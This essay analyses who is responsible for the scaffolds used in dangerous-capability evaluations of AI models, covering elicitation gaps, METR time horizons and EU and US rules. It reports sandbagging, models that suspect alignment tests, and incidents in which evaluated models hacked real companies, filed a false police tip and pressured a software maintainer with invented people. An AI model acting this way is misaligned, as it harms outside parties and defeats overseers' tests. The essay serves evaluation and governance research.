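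In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR concluded that it couldn't set an upper bound without developing additional hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

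Chance can instead make the highest observed score too high. Suppose a model's true success rate is 45% with each of ten scaffolds, and the evaluator runs each scaffold once on 100 tasks. Each measured score will typically be off by about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 53%, and the model will seem to cross a 50% threshold that it doesn't reach. Keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks prevents this error too. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement. The measured score will then be an unbiased estimate for the chosen scaffold, but still only a lower bound on what the model can do with the best one.

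### Two models and one threshold

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can complete at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. An evaluator tests two models with the same tasks, grading and budget, and runs enough attempts that chance has a negligible effect on the results.

| Scaffold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scaffold | 30% | 38% |
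| Its developer's own scaffold | 55% | 45% |
| Scaffold tuned for the model and tasks | 62% | 47% |

Under the shared scaffold, model B leads by eight points. This comparison is sound, and it would be useful to someone who plans to run one of the models in that scaffold. But only model A crosses the threshold, and it does so under a different scaffold. If the evaluator reported only the shared-scaffold result, both models would appear safe, and B would appear more dangerous than A.

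The observed elicitation gap for the shared scaffold is 32 points for A and 9 for B, so an evaluator can't measure the gap on one model and use it to correct another's score. Adding B's 9 points to A's shared score gives 39%, which is still well below the threshold and 23 points below A's demonstrated score. This pattern is plausible, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also swapped ranks on CORE-Bench when each ran in its own developer's scaffold.

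The developer's own scaffold already takes model A to 55%, and any customer with access to that scaffold could do the same, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the tuned scaffold is realistic. Model B is harder to judge because its best observed score is three points short of the threshold, and that score is a lower bound. Whether B passes depends on how much further effort counts as credible.

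### Who the test is supposed to stand in for

Suppose a skilled team could raise model B to 53% with six months of work, while an amateur using public software could reach only 47%. Then B is over the threshold if the threat is a well-funded criminal group and under it if the threat is the amateur. "Credible" has no definite meaning until the evaluator names an adversary and specifies its skills, time and money. A more capable adversary can choose from more scaffolds, so the maximum in the formula can only stay the same or rise.

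Developers' policies often leave this out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' written safety policies, and one criterion is whether the company has justified that its elicitation matches the efforts of potential threat actors. One policy scored 50% on this criterion. The company listed prompting, further training and tool use as elicitation methods but didn't link them to what any particular attacker might do.

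The adversary also affects how to read a low score. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is c/p. An attack that works 4% of the time at $10 per attempt costs $250 per success. Many criminals could afford that, even though 4% is far below a 50% threshold. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that failed attempts don't get the attacker caught.

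This kind of elicitation is called human-bounding, because it tries to put an upper limit on what people could achieve with the model. The testers stand in for the misusers, so the argument depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. A hundred full-time specialists who have read all the public research will probably find better scaffolds than a lone attacker, but they can't stand in for the whole open-source community, which will go on improving scaffolds long after the test. The developer can repeat the test as scaffolds improve. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can also tighten its protections, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded the weights.

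Generalisation-bounding elicitation instead tries to put an upper bound on what the model might do by itself in deployment if something in its real work sets off dangerous behavior that never appeared in testing. There is no human attacker, so the relevant scaffold is the one in which the developer or a customer actually runs the model. A model that writes code inside the company that made it, for example, might run for days in a scaffold with access to internal servers. An outside evaluator's simpler loop could miss what the model would be able to do there, even if it represents an amateur criminal's setup well.

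Even a perfect copy of the deployment scaffold may not show what a model can do. Searching for the best scaffold works if the model is trying to succeed, but a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could score low with every scaffold. Testers can check for this by training the model on similar tasks, penalising poor performance, and seeing whether its scores jump. This can fail if the model holds back only on a few especially important tasks that the training doesn't include, or if the people designing the training don't know how well the model could do.

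Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, and OpenAI summarises the results in its playbook. In the test, the model understood that high scores might lead to its deployment being blocked or some of its abilities being removed, but it still answered correctly. However, in 52% of these runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. The correct answers are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it believed nobody was testing it.

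OpenAI doesn't recommend any particular scaffold for tests of misalignment or of what a model tends to do, and says the question needs more work. A scaffold that supports longer runs may change which unintended behaviors appear. This could change the result of a test of the model's tendencies, whereas in a capability test it would be a side effect.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon work is the best-known example of a deliberately fixed set-up, and OpenAI cites it as an appropriate one. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on all the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

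P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, since at t = H the chance is exactly one half. With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks.

METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting for every model in a batch of estimates, but not always the same scaffold. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold from a list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fixes any spurious failures. The team then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Keeping the procedure for choosing a scaffold constant makes METR's results fairer to individual models than using one rigid scaffold would, but somewhat less strictly comparable.

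Old and new results stop being comparable when the set-up changes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to AISI's evaluation software, so it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, and both models scored significantly higher on the tasks with the old software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Anyone who compared one model's old score with another's new score would have mistaken part of the software's effect for a difference between the models.

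The set-up shows the long-run trend well. If a better scaffold doubled every model's time horizon, the doubling time would stay the same. At the pace METR estimated for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, models would reach each time horizon about four months earlier. The doubling time would shorten only if newer models gained more from the better scaffold than older ones did. That is plausible, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

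The exact figure for one model is much less reliable than the trend. In a METR (2026) post, one of the method's main authors says the slope of the trend was the important result and admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate for Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 24 hours, this result wouldn't show whether the model was above or below it. The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

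A time horizon also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for these. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

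*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR's chart misses the gains that came from Claude Code and Codex. METR has tested both and found no clear advantage over its own scaffolds for the models it tried. But the objection would be right about anyone who treated the chart as an upper limit on what models can do, because a set-up designed for comparison can't rule out a better scaffold for one particular model.

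METR has been extending its tests as models become too capable for them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but testing with a fixed set-up still isn't a search for the strongest scaffold.

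METR bases its judgements about danger on more than the time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also used the model's reasoning and OpenAI's statements about the model's expected capabilities and elicitation. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It supplemented these with its own tests, run over ten business days. Much of the evidence for that capability claim therefore came from scores that others had obtained with scaffolds METR hadn't chosen.

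## What being responsible for a scaffold includes

Responsibility for a scaffold includes at least seven duties, and different parties can hold them. For example, METR put its name to a conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 that relied partly on scaffolds other people had built, chosen and paid for.

### Seven duties

| Duty | What the party does |
|---|---|
| Supplying | Writes the scaffold, or hands over a working copy with instructions for running it |
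| Choosing | Decides which scaffold and settings a particular test will use |
| Maintaining | Keeps the scaffold working as models, interfaces and tools change |
| Validating | Checks that the scaffold works, is strong enough for the claim and can't do harm outside the test |
| Disclosing | Tells readers which scaffold, version and settings produced the result, and what faults it had |
| Paying | Covers the engineers' time and the cost of running the model |
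| Answering for faults | Explains what went wrong, corrects the result, warns anyone affected and bears the consequences |

Three parties shared these duties when Claude Opus 4.5 ran CORE-Bench in Claude Code. Anthropic supplied and maintained the scaffold, Nicholas Carlini chose it, and the HAL team validated and disclosed the result. One scaffold can also have two suppliers. If AISI's agent uses OpenAI's interface to shorten a long conversation, AISI maintains the agent but can't fix OpenAI's compression when it drops a password from the conversation.

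Paying is the easiest duty to separate from the rest. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, January 2025) says that AI companies arguably ought to bear most of the cost of evaluations because they gain the most from advanced models. But it warns against concluding that the companies should also do the work, since they have a conflict of interest when they test their own products.

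### When the score is wrong

Suppose a developer changes its interface to return the model's earlier reasoning in a new field. The evaluator's scaffold doesn't read the field, so it drops the reasoning after every step. Nothing crashes, but the model has to work out its plan again at each step, and its score falls.

The evaluator was responsible for maintaining the scaffold, but the developer knew about the change first and should have warned the people testing its models. The evaluator could also have caught the fault by rerunning tasks with a known success rate. Say a model normally solves 90% of such tasks and the fault cuts that to 60%. If the evaluator runs 20 independent tasks and investigates whenever the model solves fewer than 15, it will catch the fault about 87% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. The check has to use the new interface, because an older model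 that still uses the old one would pass despite the fault.

Evaluators also introduce hard-to-notice faults themselves. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (August 2026) that a misconfigured prompt in some of its cyber tests had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that the intended solution works.

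A missing feature raises harder questions than a broken one. Suppose the evaluator's scaffold has no compaction, so the model runs out of context on the longest cyber tasks. The model scores below the danger threshold, and the developer releases it without extra precautions. The evaluator is responsible for supplying an inadequate scaffold and not validating it properly. Its responsibility for the release depends on what it disclosed. If the evaluator reported that the scaffold had no compaction and that the score was a lower bound, the developer misused a correct result. If the evaluator concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks, it made a false claim.

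Even then, the developer shares the blame if it read the description of the set-up. It offers compaction to its own customers, so it would have known that the test left out something an ordinary attacker could use. If the evaluator asked for compaction and the developer refused, the developer is mostly at fault.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and AISI generate facts when they test for dangerous capabilities, while METR analysed evidence when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. Shlegeris thinks the two probably need different skills and doubts that one organisation has to do both. In the compaction case, the score is a fact about a model in a particular scaffold, and deciding that the model is safe is analysis. Whoever makes that decision has to ask about the scaffold, even if someone else ran the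 test.

A developer's scaffold can also distort a result if it contains instructions written for customers. For example, a coding product might tell the model to ask permission before scanning a network. An evaluator who runs it with no user present would see few attacks and might report that the model is bad at hacking. The instruction makes sense in the product, and evaluators should keep it when testing safeguards, but they must remove it when testing capabilities.

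The evaluator is responsible for noticing this, since it chose the scaffold and knows what claim it is testing. But it can't remove instructions it can't see, so the developer has to disclose all of them, including any that its servers add, and should be held responsible for the result if it withholds some. The evaluator can then run the same tasks with and without the suspect lines to see whether they change the results.

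A result can become outdated without anyone being at fault. Suppose that six months after a model's release, an outside programmer publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks from 30% to 60%, past a threshold of 50%. If the scaffold only combines a better memory with tools that were already public, the evaluator should probably have tried something like it. If it depends on a technique nobody had thought of, the original report was sound when it was written but is now out of date.

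It falls to the developer to arrange a retest, because the programmer has no contract and the evaluator may no longer have access to a version of the model without refusals. Thurnherr and colleagues expect companies to be less protective of a model after its release, so outside help may be easier to arrange by then. But an agreement that covers only the weeks before release doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the retest.

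### When a tool reaches real systems

A scaffold can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. On 9 October 2026, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company disclosed that Claude models had done things on live websites that nobody intended. It sorted the cases into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
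- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that protected data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

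The tip went to a spam folder and never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police in early October, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". Nobody disputed who was responsible, because Anthropic had supplied the model and the instructions and had chosen to run the task on live pages. But a party can't warn the people affected until it knows about the fault, which here took more than two months. Taking responsibility for faults therefore requires someone to read the transcripts soon after the run.

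Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal. Some involved federal, state or local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This makes the tests safer, but real attackers have internet access, so a capability test without it can understate what the model would do when an attacker uses it.

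Responsibility was less clear in incidents involving two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The security company Irregular had built the environment. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about the open connection.

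In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The open connection was a fault in the environment, and the false statement about it was a fault in the scaffold. Checking the prompt against the network before the runs would have exposed both. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A party can take on the duty to answer for a fault without having caused all of it.

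At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. On 9 September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, it revised its view and now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, and its behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

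Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been sealed. Both the set-up and the model were at fault, and correcting one wouldn't excuse the other. A developer has a reason to blame the set-up, because doing so protects the model's reputation. Anthropic corrected its own account, but a less careful company might not have, which is a good reason to have outsiders investigate. METR agreed to investigate these incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

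AISI's July incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately left internet access open to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Across 122 runs with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

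The connection worked as AISI intended, so checking it wouldn't have helped. The mistakes were choosing that set-up and not watching it live. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and admitted it hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

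Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Evaluators should verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision. These practices apply in full to evaluators who use their own scaffolds, so evaluators still do the validation, but the developer decides much of what it includes.

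One of the practices, which can also affect results, is to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, with limits worded as orders, such as "You should not access the internet". That line should do little harm in a hacking test on a closed network, but in a test of whether a model respects unstated limits, it would suppress the behavior the evaluator wants to measure.

### Criteria for deciding who does the work

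Thurnherr and colleagues give the most direct guidance on who should do this kind of work, comparing four arrangements. They count building the scaffold as part of developing an evaluation, along with working out the risk, writing the questions and deciding how to judge the answers.

| Who develops the evaluation | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A public body alone | Security, independence, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up other evaluators |
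| A public body with contractors | Specialist expertise, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from public bodies or AI companies | More evaluators, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

The choice depends partly on the risk. Thurnherr and colleagues ask how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and whether the party has an incentive to prevent the harm. The choice also depends on how much access to the model the method needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that it works. These criteria first identify the parties that could do the job. The choice among them then depends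 on speed, independence and, if a party's interests conflict with the public's, whether anyone would notice that its evaluation didn't work.

For a shared scaffold, the criteria mostly give the same answer. It has to run with many models, so its author needs no special access to any one of them. It usually contains nothing secret, and anyone can inspect the code. A public body or a third party can supply it, and the memo cites AISI's Inspect as an example of the tools that public bodies should publish.

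For a tuned scaffold, access and technical skill favour the developer, which knows which tools and formats the model saw in training. Incentives count against it, because a low score may let it release the model with fewer precautions. Under the memo, that conflict of interest would be acceptable if a public body could judge the quality of the work, but this is difficult with a scaffold. Inspectors can confirm that commands run and that the memory works. To show that a scaffold is too weak, they generally have to build a better one, which requires the same access and skill that favour the developer.

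When serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, Thurnherr and colleagues want whoever can develop one fastest to do it. Two weeks before a release, that is often the model's developer, which already has a scaffold ready to use. But if the prompts and tools for a bioweapons test contain classified knowledge, a public body may have to build the scaffold, even if it has less experience with the model than anyone else involved. Secrecy also limits disclosure, since publishing a strong attack scaffold would give it to attackers.

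The memo applies its criteria to three examples. It recommends that public bodies themselves develop tests of detailed bioweapons instructions, because these tests need classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps people build such weapons with unclassified information, it suggests funding third parties and possibly requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for closed-box tests of cyber misuse, because these don't need extensive access.

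That last judgement is now out of date for capability tests. AISI could run its July tests as it did only because the developers let it switch off their cyber safeguards. This kind of access now matters for cyber tests too, which strengthens the memo's proposal that public bodies negotiate access for third parties.

Thurnherr and colleagues also caution that developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation overlap. Someone who tunes a scaffold by hand may need as much access to the model as the person who runs the final test, and interpreting the score can require detailed knowledge of how the builder developed the scaffold. This limits how cleanly parties can divide the seven duties. For example, a developer can supply a scaffold for an evaluator to validate only if it also hands over its notes on what it tried and what failed.

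Uncertainty about liability affects who is willing to take on the work. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that third parties who don't know what they might be liable for will feel pressure to accept exploitative contracts. They suggest clear public guidance. They also suggest that public bodies consider taking on the liability for the first few years.

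## What laws, codes and standards require

Developers and evaluators settle most of these duties by contract. Public rules add requirements in a few places, and of those already in force, the European Union's are the most specific about elicitation.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how these companies can meet those obligations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that companies may show compliance in other ways. The Code places duties on the developers that signed it and none on outside evaluators.

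The chapter covers models, not the products built on them. But signatories accept that a risk assessment should include the software they can reasonably foresee others building around the model.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. Examples include adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts or computing budget, and training the model further. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak scaffold on the grounds that most of the industry uses a similar one.

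The appendix also requires elicitation to match, at a minimum, what the misusers in the developer's risk scenario could do and how people are expected to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold or the same tools. Expected use includes products that the developer is planning or considering, as well as products that others have built on similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

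That last condition could matter a great deal. A developer that sells access to its model can hardly rule out that customers will run it in OpenCode, where GPT-5.4 did far better on CORE-Bench than with CORE-Agent. If a dangerous capability evaluation showed the same gap, a developer that had tested only with a scaffold like CORE-Agent would fall short of the Code's minimum.

The minimum for misuse is vaguer because each developer writes its own risk scenarios and so decides how skilled and well funded the misuser is. The Code describes a potential model thief much more precisely, as an attacker comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

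Suppose a developer used the same description for elicitation. Ten people working for three months have about 650 working days between them. The Code considers 20 business days the shortest appropriate period for most tests, and five evaluators have 100 working days between them in that time. Better access and closer knowledge of the model could make up some of the difference, but the developer would have to argue that they do.

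These rules apply to the full risk assessment, which a developer must complete at least before putting a model on the market. The developer also runs lighter tests during development, at points it chooses, and these don't have to meet the elicitation standard. A lighter test with a poor scaffold could therefore miss a jump in ability that only shows up shortly before release.

### What the Code gives outside evaluators

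A developer must also ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model, and the same appendix covers those tests. The developer therefore complies only if the evaluator's scaffold is state of the art. But a developer that rewrote the scaffold to meet the elicitation standard might undermine the evaluator's independence. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions.

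The Code instead tries to get strong outside tests by listing what the developer must provide:

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as an example
- a computing budget that allows long runs, parallel runs and repeats
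- adequate staffing and engineering support, including for finding bugs and refusals that lower the score

METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the four weeks the Code gives as an example. A shorter period isn't automatically a breach, because the Code allows the time to vary with the risk and the method. But an evaluator that asks for four weeks can now cite an official text.

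The requirement to provide engineering support is the closest the Code comes to a duty to maintain the scaffold. If a change to the developer's interface broke the evaluator's scaffold, the developer would have to provide resources for finding the fault. However, the developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without express permission. This protects the integrity of the test, but the people most likely to recognise the fault can't see the transcripts unless the evaluator shares them.

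The list doesn't include the developer's own scaffold, and the Code doesn't settle whether the developer must provide it. An evaluator could argue that it must, because the glossary says that "including" introduces a minimum set, not a complete one. The developer could reply that it has to provide information only "as appropriate", and that a working copy of its software is more than information.

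### When a developer may go without an outside test

One of the Code's two exemptions covers a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no reason to expect that the new model could cause harm in new ways or that it materially increases risk.

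The choice of scaffold could decide whether a model qualifies for the exemption from outside evaluation. Suppose the earlier model scores 40% and the new one 38% with a scaffold that has no compaction, but the new one would score 55% with compaction. The new model looks no more dangerous than its predecessor only because the scaffold ends its longer runs. To help prevent this, the Code requires the benchmarks to meet its normal evaluation standards, including those for elicitation, and asks for a wide safety margin. But the developer judges whether the model qualifies, and the exemption removes the outside evaluator who might have noticed the problem. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives only the developer's written justification.

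### Safety margins and reports

The Code accepts that even a careful test may understate what a model can do. When a developer compares a result with its danger thresholds, it must include a safety margin that takes account of possible under-elicitation and of how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. In simple form, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold if

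measured score + margin ≥ threshold

If better scaffolds had raised the scores of a developer's earlier models by about 10 points after release, the developer might add a 10-point margin to a new model's score. With that margin, a model that scored 44% would be over a 50% threshold. The Code doesn't set a number, so the developer could choose a smaller margin and defend it.

Developers must also report to the AI Office on how they tested each model, including how they elicited it, how the scores varied between settings, and what access and resources the evaluators had. A developer can let outside evaluators send the information about themselves directly to the Office, if they do so when the developer sends its report.

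The report must contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In an agent test, these could be transcripts of whole runs. If a scaffold fault affects a share f of the runs, the chance that at least one of five transcripts contains it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)⁵

A fault that occurs in 20% of runs has about a 67% chance of appearing in a sample of five transcripts, and a fault that occurs in 5% of runs has only about a 23% chance. The Office would need 59 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault, and someone would still have to recognise it. The Office can ask for more samples after the first five.

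### Testing after release

The Code makes it easier to retest a released model when a better scaffold appears. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the Code's conditions.

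The developer normally can't block or delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. It can delay longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk, and disclosing a powerful new attack scaffold might well do so. These rules don't require an evaluator to run the test again. A developer whose model counts as similarly safe or safer doesn't have to provide the access.

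### The Commission's own evaluations

The AI Office no longer has to rely only on tests by others. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. These powers come from the Act, so they apply whether or not a developer has signed the Code.

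If the Office runs a test, it needs a scaffold. It could build one, use a public one such as AISI's standard agent, or ask the developer for one. Under the Code, a developer can show that its tests are reproducible by securely giving the Office its evaluation code, environment and elicitation techniques. The Office could then repeat the developer's test, swap the scaffold and see whether the score changes. But this is one of several ways to show reproducibility, so the Office can't count on every developer choosing it.

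Martino Lena thinks access alone won't be enough. Developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing requires them to disclose that these were choices they made. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them.

This leaves a gap for scaffolds, because a developer can accurately describe its scaffold without disclosing that scores were still rising when its engineers stopped improving it. The AI Office would then know how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, but would have little basis for judging how large the safety margin should be.

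### California and New York

Two American states have laws on frontier models: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act. Both mainly require large developers to publish information. When they were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, wrote that they would make major developers publish safety protocols describing how they assess and reduce risk.

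A duty to publish a protocol makes the developer responsible for part of the disclosure, but it doesn't by itself require the developer to use a strong scaffold or give an evaluator a working copy. A developer could truthfully state that it tests its models with "appropriate tools" and still tell readers almost nothing about the test conditions.

The state laws also define critical safety incidents, which affects who is responsible when a test goes wrong. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the definitions include cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. Such a case could begin in an outside evaluator's scaffold, so an evaluator that saw one would need to tell the developer quickly.

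California still has decisions to make about how to apply its law, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that these will influence AI governance elsewhere. The state is also interested in making outside audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An audit requirement would raise the question of scaffolds much more directly than a publication requirement, because someone would have to decide what makes an audit good enough.

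### Bills before Congress

Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI in December 2026, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. For scaffolds, the proposals differ mainly in who would run the tests.

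The FRONTIER Act would rely on private organisations that the government licenses as verifiers. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, shows in detail how such a system might work. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. Each of these developers would have to retain a verifier for ongoing assessment, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

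To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan stating which benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use, how it would keep them up to date, and which subcontractors would help. The regulator would set minimum requirements for assessments and approve the verifier's proposed methods.

The July text defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and precautions are adequate, so a verifier might not run a scaffold of its own. It might run its own capability tests or mostly read the developer's results. Unless the minimum requirements ruled out relying mostly on those results, the developer's scaffold could remain the only one anyone had tried.

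Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, welcomes this flexibility because the bill doesn't fix a single testing method in law and competing verifiers could improve their methods over time. Flexibility is useful because a scaffold written into a statute would soon be out of date. Competition is riskier because developers would choose among the verifiers and might prefer one whose scaffold tended to produce low danger scores. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest and funding that are meant to limit this risk.

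The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out not to have adequate protection against catastrophic risk. In the second case, the verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame.

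Suppose a verifier approved a model after testing it with a scaffold that had no compaction, and the model later proved capable of much more serious cyberattacks than its safeguards were built for. Disclosing the missing feature in the report probably wouldn't be enough for the verifier to keep its licence. The verifier would have to show that its own methods didn't cause the failure, and a scaffold that cuts off long attacks is a defect in those methods. Ordinary scientific practice is less strict, because a clearly stated limitation protects the person who reported it.

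The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, also relies on independent verifiers but would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Under that system, an inadequate scaffold could lead the government to approve a model that it would have blocked after a better test. Officials would therefore have good reason to examine the scaffold themselves, even if a private verifier had chosen it.

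The SAFE AI Act would give the government a more direct role by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The sponsors published an outline in November. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

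Embedded government evaluators could probably learn a developer's scaffold more easily than evaluators with only remote access, but they might also come to depend on it. A government team that used the company's software because it was already running on site would be formally independent, yet every fault in that software could affect its evaluations.

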